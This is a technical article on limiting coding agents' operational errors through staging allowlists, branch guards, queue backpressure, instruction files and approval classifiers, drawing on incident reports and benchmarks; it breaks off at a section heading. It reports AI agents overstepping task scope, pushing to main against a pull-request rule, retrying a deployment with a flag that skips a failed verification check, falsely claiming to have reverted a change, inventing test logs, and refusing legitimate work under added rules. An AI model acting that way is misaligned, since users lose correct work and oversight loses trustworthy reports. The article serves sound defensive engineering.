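# Staging allowlists, branch guards and queue backpressure: limiting an automated agent's own operational errors

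## How an unattended agent commits code and queues work

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Staging allowlists, branch guards and queue backpressure limit the harm such an agent can do by mistake. A staging allowlist restricts which files the agent may save into a project's history, and a branch guard restricts which line of that history it may write to. Backpressure is a signal that makes the agent slow down or stop when it submits work faster than other machines can finish it. The mistakes are ordinary ones, such as saving a log file along with a bug fix, changing the live version of a product instead of a draft, or submitting two hundred test runs when one would do.

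Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes one by one. Users accept 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model judges the riskier actions in the user's place, and many commands run without a person seeing them first. Simon Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026.

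### From an edited file to a build server

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the date format on a company's invoices, then goes to lunch.

The model can only produce text. A harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, executes the commands in that text and returns the results so the model can produce the next command. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the open-source agent OpenDev, whose harness also condenses older results when a session outgrows what the model can take in at once. A branch name that appeared an hour ago may therefore reach the model only in a summary, or not at all.

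The invoice program is in a repository, a folder whose changes Git records. MIT CSAIL's *Version Control and Git* calls Git the de facto standard for version control. The agent edits `dates.py`, writes a new test in `test_dates.py` and runs the test suite, which leaves behind a file called `debug.log`. All three files are now in the working directory, but Git has recorded none of the changes.

The staging area (or index) is Git's list of the exact file contents that the next commit will record. The command `git add dates.py` adds that file's current contents to the list. Staging is a separate step so that a programmer can choose what to commit. In the MIT course notes' example, a programmer who has added debugging statements throughout the code while fixing a bug can commit the fix and leave the statements out. If the agent stages `dates.py` and then edits it again, the commit records the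 earlier version. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* shows this with an example.

New files stay out of a commit until somebody adds them, so `debug.log` is harmless so far. But running `git add` on a folder stages everything inside it, and `git commit -a` stages every changed file that Git already tracks. The same chapter of the manual has a warning that `-a` sometimes includes unwanted changes. A `.gitignore` file can list patterns for Git to leave out, such as `*.log`, but it only helps with files that somebody anticipated.

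The agent then runs `git commit -m "Fix invoice date format"`. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project as it stands in the staging area, so a file missing from the staging area is also missing from the snapshot. A committed snapshot is very hard to lose, according to Git's introductory chapter, but uncommitted work can be lost permanently.

A branch is a name that points to one commit. For example, `main` might point to the version customers use, and `fix-dates` to a repair in progress. When the agent commits, Git adds the new snapshot to whichever branch is checked out in that directory and moves that branch's pointer to it, leaving existing commits unchanged. The commit command has no argument for the branch, so it looks the same on `fix-dates` as on `main`. A repository can also have several worktrees, which are separate working directories, each with its own staging area and checked-out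 branch, so one agent can repair dates while another redraws the logo.

So far, everything has happened on one machine. A remote is a copy of the repository somewhere else, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub, and `git push origin fix-dates` sends the new commits to the remote nicknamed `origin`. The full form of the command names both the local branch and the remote branch, which may differ. For example, `git push origin fix-dates:main` sends commits from the local draft branch to `main` on the remote. An ordinary push adds commits to the remote branch, while a force push replaces the branch's history with the sender's version and can drop commits that colleagues added in the meantime.

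A push usually triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run when code arrives. For example, a server might rebuild the invoice program and test it on a clean machine. Many teams also deploy code pushed to `main` to customers straight away. wshoffner.dev's *Stop Letting Agents Push to Main* describes an agent that runs `git add .`, which stages everything in the current folder, then commits and pushes to `main`, sending unreviewed code on its way to production. Karakun (2026) recounted an incident in which an agent emptied two main branches during routine maintenance, and one of the commits triggered a production deployment.

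### Hooks and job queues

A hook is a script that runs automatically before or after an action. One that runs before can block the action. For example, a team might write a hook that rejects any commit containing a `.log` file. Git's reference manual describes many hooks, five of which matter here. The `pre-commit` and `pre-push` hooks run on the agent's machine and abort the commit or push if the script exits with an error code. On the remote, `pre-receive` and `update` run just before a branch moves and can reject the push. The `post-receive` hook runs after the remote has accepted the push, so it can't block anything, but it can notify people.

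Where a hook runs matters because whoever runs `git commit` can skip the local `pre-commit` hook with `--no-verify`, while someone pushing commits has no such option for hooks on the remote. Agent harnesses also have hooks. OpenDev, for example, can run a user's script before the agent uses a tool and block the action depending on the script's result.

A job queue holds jobs that senders have submitted until workers take them out and run them. In the invoice example, the agent is a sender, each push submits one CI job, and the build servers are the workers.

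Suppose eight build servers each take ten minutes per job, so together they finish 48 jobs an hour. If an agent pushes after every small edit and submits 60 jobs an hour, the backlog grows by 12 jobs an hour, even if nobody else uses the system. After five hours, 60 jobs are waiting, and a colleague who pushes an urgent repair waits about 75 minutes for it to start, assuming first come, first served. The servers can catch up after a short burst, but if jobs keep arriving faster than the servers finish them, the wait grows until somebody adds servers or the agent submits fewer jobs.

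### Three errors along the way

An operational error is harm that an agent causes while doing legitimate work, without malice or an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 547 reported incidents, similarly defines operational safety failures as unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use. Three such errors can occur between editing code and building it.

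Over-staging means adding files or deletions to the staging area that the task did not call for. In the invoice example, `git add .` would stage `debug.log` and any password file in the folder. A person who types plain `git commit` gets an editor window that lists the current branch and every file about to be committed, so they will usually notice an unexpected name. The `-m` option supplies the message on the command line and skips that window. Agents usually use this option, according to Willison in *Using Git with coding agents*. Git still prints the branch and the number of changed files where the model can see them, but only after creating the commit.

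Accidental deletions are worse. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, spikelab described a setup in which one hook staged each file that Claude edited and another committed whatever was staged when the session ended. The Git index had gone missing, so when the first hook ran, Git built a new one containing a single file instead of 877. The second hook then committed it. Since a commit records the whole index, the new snapshot lacked the other 876 files. Both hooks had worked as intended, but almost anyone who saw a list of 876 deletions would have stopped the commit.

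An agent writes to the wrong branch when it commits or pushes to a branch that its task didn't call for changing. tianpan.co's *The branch state your coding agent forgot to check* (2026) describes one way this happens. An agent runs `git status` early in a session and keeps relying on the result. A dozen steps later, the user switches the same directory to `main` in a second terminal window. The agent's next edits succeed, because the operating system writes files without regard to branches, and if the agent then commits, the commit goes to `main`. A developer is more likely to notice the switch, because many developers set up their command line to show the current branch beside every command, as the MIT notes recommend. An agent knows the current branch only if it checks again or the harness reports the branch automatically.

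Flooding a queue means submitting more jobs than the workers can run. An agent can do this by pushing after every edit, by resubmitting a job that seems stuck, or by starting several subagents (helper agents that each take part of the task) that all submit at once. Typing speed limits how fast people submit jobs, and people also see a dashboard fill up or hear complaints from colleagues. An agent typically gets a confirmation within a second, but the confirmation doesn't show how many jobs are waiting. A missing result can also look like a failure, which invites the agent to try again. Few cases have been reported. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 14 incidents of resource exhaustion and 2 of an agent stuck in a loop, and neither category is specifically about queues. In one of the 14, an agent found a process using 401% of a processor core's capacity and launched more background servers.

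The comparison with a person overstates a little how much people notice. Somebody doing the work directly notices odd file names and long waits, but somebody who only approves an agent's commands is less well placed to catch them. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, reported by Willison, the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 89%. That estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, but the testers' refusal rate is low enough to rule out a tired reviewer as the standard of safety.

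### Errors and attacks

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal in ways the user would not have approved. It may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, for instance by treating a shared branch as its own. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Operational errors are the overeager actions and the honest mistakes.

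In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent matched a pattern against the branches on the remote and issued a delete command, though the user may have wanted to delete only the local copies. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job on the cluster whose name looked closest, which could have belonged to somebody else.

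Willison, too, distinguishes accidents from prompt injection, and worries more about prompt injection. The distinction matters for designing safeguards because an attacker looks for a way around a check, whereas an agent that has made a mistake will usually stop when a check blocks it. But an agent sometimes bypasses a check without any attacker involved. Anthropic's log also describes an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check and which, trying to finish its task, retried with a flag that skips verification. A guard against operational errors has to account for agents that try to bypass it in this way.

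### Where the limit could sit

One approach is to trust the agent's judgement and improve it with better models, clearer instructions, or a second model that reviews each action, as auto mode does. This handles situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but the judgement is sometimes wrong.

A script on the agent's machine can refuse a change, so the decision isn't left to the model. The script compares the staged files with an allowlist, or the current branch with a list of forbidden ones, and gives the same result every time. The repository host can also refuse changes, independently of the agent's machine, if the owner marks `main` as a protected branch. The host then applies rules to that branch, such as requiring review before merging. wshoffner.dev favors enforcement at the host and calls an unprotected `main` the most common mistake among developers who use coding agents.

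A cap on the volume of work limits how many jobs an agent can submit in an hour, regardless of whether each job is correct. It therefore also limits the damage from errors that no other check anticipated.

The remaining approach is to make errors easy to undo and worry less about preventing them. Willison writes that "everything in git can always be undone", so trying things carries little risk. This is nearly true of committed work but not of uncommitted work. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, several subagents had made overlapping edits in one working directory, and an unattended recovery attempt ran commands that wipe uncommitted changes. According to a reply in the thread, git usually cannot recover such work. Effects outside the repository are even harder to undo. Vanlightly, in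 *Remediation*, gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read.

Most practitioners combine these views but differ on which one they rely on most. Bui built OpenDev with five safety layers, from instructions in the prompt to user-written hooks, and meant each to work even if the others fail. Anthropic lets auto mode edit files inside the project without review, because version control makes those edits easy to inspect later, but by default it instructs the reviewing model to block direct pushes to `main`. wshoffner.dev would have the host block those pushes rather than rely on a model's judgement.

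## Relying on the agent's judgement and instructions

The main argument for relying on the agent's judgement instead of hard limits is that hard limits block legitimate work as well as mistakes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. At the loosest setting, the agent had administrator rights, a writable file system and open network access. At the strictest, it ran as an ordinary user, could write to only a few folders and could reach only approved network addresses. Under the strictest setting, every model's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and every model cost more to run, by 16% to 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because the policy forbade something the task required.

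These restrictions are much broader than a rule about which files may enter a commit, and the tasks come from a benchmark that normally lets agents change anything in their containers. The results therefore don't measure how much a staging allowlist or a branch guard would reduce an agent's success rate. But they show that a limit that sounds harmless can make an agent fail more tasks. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the comparison, losing administrator rights alone cut the success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%.

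Models also improve, while a script stays the same until somebody rewrites it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two models on 682 tasks with nobody approving their commands. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks, and the newer GLM-5.3-Flash in 19.7%. The models come from different companies, so age isn't the only difference between them. Karakun's developer also replayed the task that had led an agent to empty two branches, this time without any written rules. In all five runs, the agent avoided the original bug and checked its own output before committing. That is encouraging, although five clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of around 45%.

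Finally, whether an action is a mistake sometimes depends on what the user wanted. A script can count the files that a commit would delete, but it can't determine whether the user asked the agent to retire an old module. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for rebuilding a program from scratch. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it removes temporary build files, and in another it removes the source code and the Git history. A rule that always permits or always forbids the command will be wrong in one of the two projects. Someone has to compare the command's effect with the user's request, and in an unattended session a model has to do this.

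### Instruction files

The simplest way to guide an agent's judgement is to write down what it should do. An instruction file is a text file that the harness adds to the model's context, the text the model works from. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`.

Karakun's developer published five short rules about Git. One requires the agent to run `git diff --cached --stat`, which lists the staged files and the size of each change, before every commit. The agent must account for every file on the list and stop if it finds a file or deletion it didn't intend. In the invoice example, an agent that followed this rule would notice `debug.log` before committing it. Another rule requires changes to reach the default branch through a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another, which people and automatic tests can check before the merge. A third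 requires the agent to stop and tell the user after a rejected push.

Instruction files are easy to write, and a general rule can cover cases its author didn't foresee. However, each line takes up context on every turn, and its influence weakens over long sessions, an effect Bui calls instruction fade-out. OpenDev's harness counteracts this by inserting reminders just before the agent makes the relevant decision, so a rule about commits might reappear before a commit. OpenDev also leaves out instruction sections that don't apply to the current situation.

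Agents sometimes break even explicit, recent instructions. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent modified a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had reverted the change when it hadn't. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 89 incidents at least partly to what they call contextual forgetting, in which an agent loses track of the workspace's state or overrides constraints from earlier in the session.

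Karakun's developer tested the pull-request rule. Without any Git rules, the agent pushed a routine change straight to `main`. With the rule in the instruction file, it created a branch. The developer then changed the scenario so that production was down, a bad commit on `main` had broken the build, and the team couldn't work until somebody fixed it. In 2 of 7 runs of this scenario, the agent pushed its fix straight to `main`. Both fixes were correct, and the agent had verified them.

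Seven runs are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%, and a different emergency might give a different result. The developer doesn't name the model used in these runs. But two violations are enough to show that the rule isn't a hard limit. The agent treats it as a strong default and weighs it against other considerations, such as a blocked team.

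Whether those two pushes were errors is debatable. An engineer on call might have done the same, and some teams would be glad to have a working build. But a pull request is meant to have somebody or something else check the change before it reaches `main`, and in both runs only the agent checked it. The agent that emptied the two branches in the original incident was also trying to revert a bad commit. A team that wants an emergency exception can write one into the file, with conditions, but enforcing a rule without exceptions takes something stronger than a file.

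### Rules learned from past failures

Most instruction files contain whatever rules their writers happened to think of, often after something went wrong. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tried to derive the rules systematically. They started with 642 recorded failures of coding agents on 382 tasks, wrote rules from the 461 failures on 282 of those tasks, and kept the other 100 tasks for testing.

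Each recorded failure first becomes a structured finding, which states the situation, what the agent did, what resulted, the evidence for it and the stage of work. For example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent edits the failing test so that it passes. The finding then becomes a rule with five parts:

- **When:** the task calls for a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug.
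- **Do not:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** changes to the project, and validation.

Unlike a simple prohibition, the "unless" part lets the agent edit tests when editing tests is the job. Dai and Wang then merged duplicates, folded narrow rules into general ones where this didn't forbid anything extra, and kept rules separate where they called for different responses. This reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules in five groups. Before using a tool, the agent picks the group that fits the work and loads only the relevant rules. The version control rule requires the agent to check the target and the authority for the action, preserve the user's changes, and inspect the result. These rules are still text in the model's context, and AgentGuard doesn't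 intercept commands or change the agent's permissions.

Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, attempted each of the 100 held-out tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers read all 600 records. With the rules, the share of runs with at least one abnormal action, such as changing files outside the task's scope or making a claim that the evidence didn't support, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share in which the agent did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The rules added only 2.5% to the average cost of a run.

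The rules that brought this improvement also led the agent to refuse or abandon legitimate work that it could have done safely. This happened in 19.3% of the runs with rules and in none of the runs without them. The share of runs that completed all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. An agent with 15 written warnings therefore also over-blocks, a problem with hard limits that relying on judgement was supposed to avoid.

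There are several reasons to expect smaller gains in ordinary work. Every task contained one step designed to trip the agent up, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, and the rules came from failures on tasks of the same design. All test runs used one repository. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appeared in the records, but the drop in abnormal runs is large and reviewer bias seems unlikely to explain most of it. For unattended use, the remaining failures matter more than the drop. Abnormal behavior occurred both with and without the rules on 33 of the 100 tasks, and more than a quarter of runs with the rules still contained an abnormal action.

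### Vague requests and the option to ask

Written rules help less when the request leaves out something important. "Delete the old branch" is clear between colleagues who both know which branch is old, but an agent may find four candidates and have to ask or guess.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, a benchmark that measures which of these two things agents do. It contains 69 families of DevOps tasks (work on building, releasing and running software), including deleting stale branches, removing a worktree and rolling back a release. Each family draws on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per family and produced 31 variants by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The variants differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely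 they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay in a contained development system or spread through a shared or production one (two levels). The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same within a family, so differences in behavior come from the wording.

Five combinations of harness and model ran all the tasks with confirmation prompts switched off. A script compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else, and an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task needed.

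| Harness and model | Agent acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs in which the agent acted | Agent asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
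| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract says the agent overstepped in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range is a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. The agent overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. This lower range measures how often a vague request leads the agent to overstep, since it includes the runs in which the agent stopped to ask and did no damage. The higher range shows that when the agent decided to go ahead, it was wrong more often than right in all five combinations.

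How clearly the instruction named the target made the biggest difference. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", safe successes fell to 8.6% and wrong targets rose to 75.1%. Yet the agents were only slightly more hesitant, acting on 59.5% of the vaguest instructions compared with 70.9% of those with an exact target. Unclear wording about the action did less harm, because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows which object the user means.

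The potential damage made little difference to how agents behaved. They acted on 65.5% of the instructions where a mistake would be contained and on 64.0% of those where it would spread. Among the runs in which they acted, 42.4% and 43.0% respectively were safe successes. This is a serious problem for the view that agents can be trusted to judge, because anyone relying on their judgement expects more care when more is at stake. The test is fairly weak, since only the wording changed and it covered only two levels of potential damage. But the pattern held in all five combinations, and the more dangerous wording never reduced the rate of action by more than five percentage points.

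UnderspecBench doesn't estimate how often agents make mistakes at work, because most of its instructions are deliberately vague and its containers lack clues that a real workplace offers. The benchmark also accepts only one action per task as correct, so an agent occasionally loses credit for a defensible alternative. Agents exceeded the scope in at most 37.6% of runs on tasks such as editing a repository or releasing a build, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure.

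The choice of models is a larger limitation. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, and larger models may well handle vague requests better. However, DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8% of all runs, and also the highest rate of overstepping, because it nearly always went ahead. Training that rewards finished tasks may make a model better at completing them without making it better at recognizing when a task is unclear.

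Harnesses can make asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or an analysis and left the task undone. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex has a more prominent way to ask, though they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses and DeepSeek-v4 almost never did.

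Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the potential damage grew. When the target is missing, there is an obvious question to ask, such as which of four branches to delete, but a dangerous setting doesn't suggest any particular question. A tool for asking questions therefore doesn't help much in dangerous settings unless a rule requires the agent to confirm dangerous actions.

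If an agent asks a question while the user is away, the work stops until they return. That is usually better than deleting the wrong branch, but it removes much of the benefit of running the agent unattended. A simpler remedy is for the user to name the exact branch, folder or job before leaving. This helps a great deal, though agents still overstepped in nearly a third of the runs in which they acted on an exactly named target.

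### A second model that approves commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March. In this mode, a second model approves commands. Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users in July.

Anthropic built it because users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later put the rate at 97% in the announcement that Willison reported on. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since an agent that mostly proposes safe commands should get most of them approved. Two other findings make carelessness a more likely explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do refuse some kinds of request. And in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

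The second model checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. It doesn't check edits inside the project or actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Anthropic calls this model a classifier because it sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer without an explanation, and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

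The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier checks the command against more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and what the user has authorized. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user authorizes it. By default, for example, the agent may push to the branch it is working on, but the classifier should block a force push.

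When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to intervene, or shuts down if it is running without an interface.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The fast stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions over fewer misses, but someone running an agent on a production system might prefer the opposite.

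In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier would treat this as permission for a force push that the user never mentioned. This resembles the problem in UnderspecBench, except that the classifier, rather than the agent, is guessing what the user meant.

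Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the best evidence that the classifier does better than people in practice, but the comparison has weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and a model graded the harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions in either mode. In the announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

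The 89% block rate from the tester experiment may not carry over to operational errors either, because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas `git add .` and `git push` are routine. Karakun's agent was running in auto mode when it emptied two branches, and each command looked ordinary on its own. The classifier that Anthropic first described didn't receive command output, so it had no list of the files that `git add .` would stage. Anthropic has since given it more information, including the repository's current status before commands that could discard uncommitted work.

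### Judging effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode independently on two benchmarks in October 2026, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request causes harm. In the second, YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch.

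On SABER, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On YoloFS-Ext, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The runs without approval used a different harness, so not all of the difference is due to the classifier. Anthropic's own models might also have done better. Only 174 of SABER's tasks are about operational errors, in which the agent makes a mistake on a reasonable request. The others involve planted instructions or requests that are themselves dangerous.

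The approvers failed because they could not tell dangerous tasks from safe ones by reading only the conversation. Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. When Wu and colleagues had a strong model approve commands from the conversation alone, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

The paper's system, Caper, then gave the same model a report of what the command actually did. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated copy of its working environment), runs the command in the container with the network disconnected, and records which files changed, what the command tried to send and which passwords or keys it read. The approver compares this record with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent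 a reason. Harm fell to 7.8% and mistaken blocks to 1.0%. In one case, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Caper supports the claim that judgement can catch what fixed rules miss, as long as the judge can see the result. Caper disconnects the network first because a snapshot can't reverse an email or a push that has already left the container, so an agent that needs the network would need a more elaborate setup. For commits, Git can list the staged files before the commit exists, so an approver could see what it would contain without running anything in a sandbox.

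It also matters who judges the agent's changes. Wu and colleagues tested another system, YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to undo anything wrong. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36, it undid nothing despite being shown the summary, and 33 ended in harm.

None of these tests covers flooding a job queue, which isn't among SABER's eight categories of harm. A classifier would struggle to prevent it because each push is a normal command, and neither the command nor the user's request shows how many jobs are already waiting.

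### What reported incidents can show

Neither benchmarks with planted traps nor user reports can show how often agents make mistakes in everyday work, although user reports reflect that work more closely.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, which three people read to identify the 547 incidents. An incident can belong to several categories. Destructive operations, such as deleting code without permission, account for 134 incidents, leaked secrets for 44, resource exhaustion for 14 and looping for 2. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity.

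Of the 16,586 problem reports, 547 (3.3%) turned out to describe a safety failure. Calculating an error rate would require the number of sessions or commands in which an agent could have gone wrong, which the issue trackers don't record. Agents would look quite safe if the 134 destructive operations came from a million sessions, but reckless if they came from ten thousand.

The count of failures is also uncertain, since it includes only those that somebody noticed, reported, and described well enough to pass the filter. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a stray log file in a commit. In one incident, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. Many smaller errors of this kind have probably never reached an issue tracker, and when a queue is slow for an afternoon, the people waiting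 in it may not suspect the agent. The low counts for exhausted resources and loops are therefore weak evidence that these errors are rare.

The same caution applies to the finding that over 65% of the incidents arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration. These tasks may be especially risky, or developers may use agents for them more often. The study does establish that severe failures happen in ordinary use without an attacker, and that agents sometimes hide them. In 86 incidents an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. A user who relies on the agent's own account would miss these failures, so any check on an unattended agent should read the state of the repository directly.

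## Staging allowlists that commit only declared files

Over-staging usually starts with a shortcut. An agent that has repaired two files can name both when it stages them, or it can stage every change in the directory and assume that those two files are the only ones. The shortcut comes in several versions, which Git's manual distinguishes by the files they include:

| Command | New files | Changed files | Deleted files | Where it applies |
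|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git add -A` | yes | yes | yes | the whole working directory |
| `git add .` | yes | yes | yes | the current folder and everything below it |
| `git add -u` | no | yes | yes | the whole working directory |
| `git commit -a` | no | yes | yes | the whole working directory |

All four include deletions. Older versions of Git skipped deleted files when staging a folder, so old advice on this point, which is presumably in models' training data, can be wrong.

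Agents also create and modify files that their task didn't call for, and `git add -A` would stage every one of them. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unrequested side effects, agents created unrequested draft or test files in up to 10.33% of cases on coding tasks, and in up to 79% of runs on tasks that involved running or testing existing code. On file management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. These are the highest rates in the benchmark, so a typical agent would do better.

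Even a harmless extra file can make a project's history less useful for debugging. `git bisect` searches that history for the commit that introduced a bug, and the result is much less useful if that commit mixed a repair with three unrelated jobs. PhotoStructure's *Clean commits* makes this complaint and argues that agents have made tangled working directories normal, where they used to be an occasional lapse.

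### Sessions that share a staging area

Agents that work in the same directory share its staging area, so one agent can commit another's unfinished work without editing or staging it. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* (2026) describes a case in which the author staged and committed two documentation files while two other agents were partway through a cleanup in the same repository. Those agents had already staged 32 deletions. `git add` adds to whatever the staging area already contains, and a plain `git commit` records all of it, so the commit included the deletions.

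The author had staged only the right two files, so staging by name doesn't prevent this error. A written rule didn't prevent it either. A few minutes earlier, the author had told another agent to check the staged files before every commit, but then skipped the check because a two-file change felt safe. Nothing was lost, because the replacements for the deleted files were already in place.

Kumar, in *git commit -- file.go Doesn't Limit Scope. It Does the Opposite*, reports a less obvious version with ten agents in one directory. Each agent selected its own lines with `git add -p`, which stages parts of a file, then ran `git commit -- <file>`, apparently to keep the commit narrow. But this form of the command discards the selection and commits the whole file as it stands on disk. One commit took in five sections of another agent's Makefile changes, and a second took in two other agents' changelog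 entries. These lines all entered the history, but under the wrong agent's name.

The title of Kumar's article slightly overstates the problem, because `git commit -- <file>` leaves out other files, even staged ones. It would have kept the 32 deletions out of the two-file commit. In *Agent rules for git*, steipete (2025) tells agents to commit this way for that reason. The command separates the agents' work only if no two of them edit the same file.

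Kumar's remedy is a short script that counts the unstaged lines in each file before such a commit and aborts if it finds any. The script misses unstaged changes to binary files such as images, because Git prints a dash instead of a line count for them and the script treats the dash as zero. Another agent can also edit the file between the check and the commit. For files that everybody edits, such as a changelog, Kumar has each agent write a separate fragment, and a final step merges them.

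Giving each agent its own worktree avoids the shared staging area, and Kumar would do that first if starting over. But a worktree still collects its own agent's leftover files, and it can contain secrets. An example in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation copies `.env.local` and a credentials file into every new worktree.

### Why .gitignore is a weaker device

Most projects already have a `.gitignore` file, which lists what to leave out of commits. An allowlist lists what may go in, so it also keeps out files nobody thought of. For example, many projects ignore `.env`, a common name for a file of passwords and settings. That pattern doesn't match `.env.local`, so `git add .` stages `.env.local` unless another pattern covers it.

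According to Git's manual, `.gitignore` patterns also don't affect files that Git already tracks. If somebody committed `config/secrets.json` and later added it to `.gitignore`, `git commit -a` will still commit changes to it. For the same reason, `.gitignore` can't stop an agent from committing a deletion or another session's edit to existing code.

An agent can also override the ignore patterns. If it names an ignored file, `git add` fails and lists the ignored files, but `git add -f` stages the file anyway. An agent trying to get past the error may well use `-f` next.

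`.gitignore` is still useful for keeping build output and log files out of `git status`, which makes the remaining changes easier to read. But its rules are for the project in general, and whether a commit should include a change to the search code, for example, depends on the task.

### The allowlist as an algorithm

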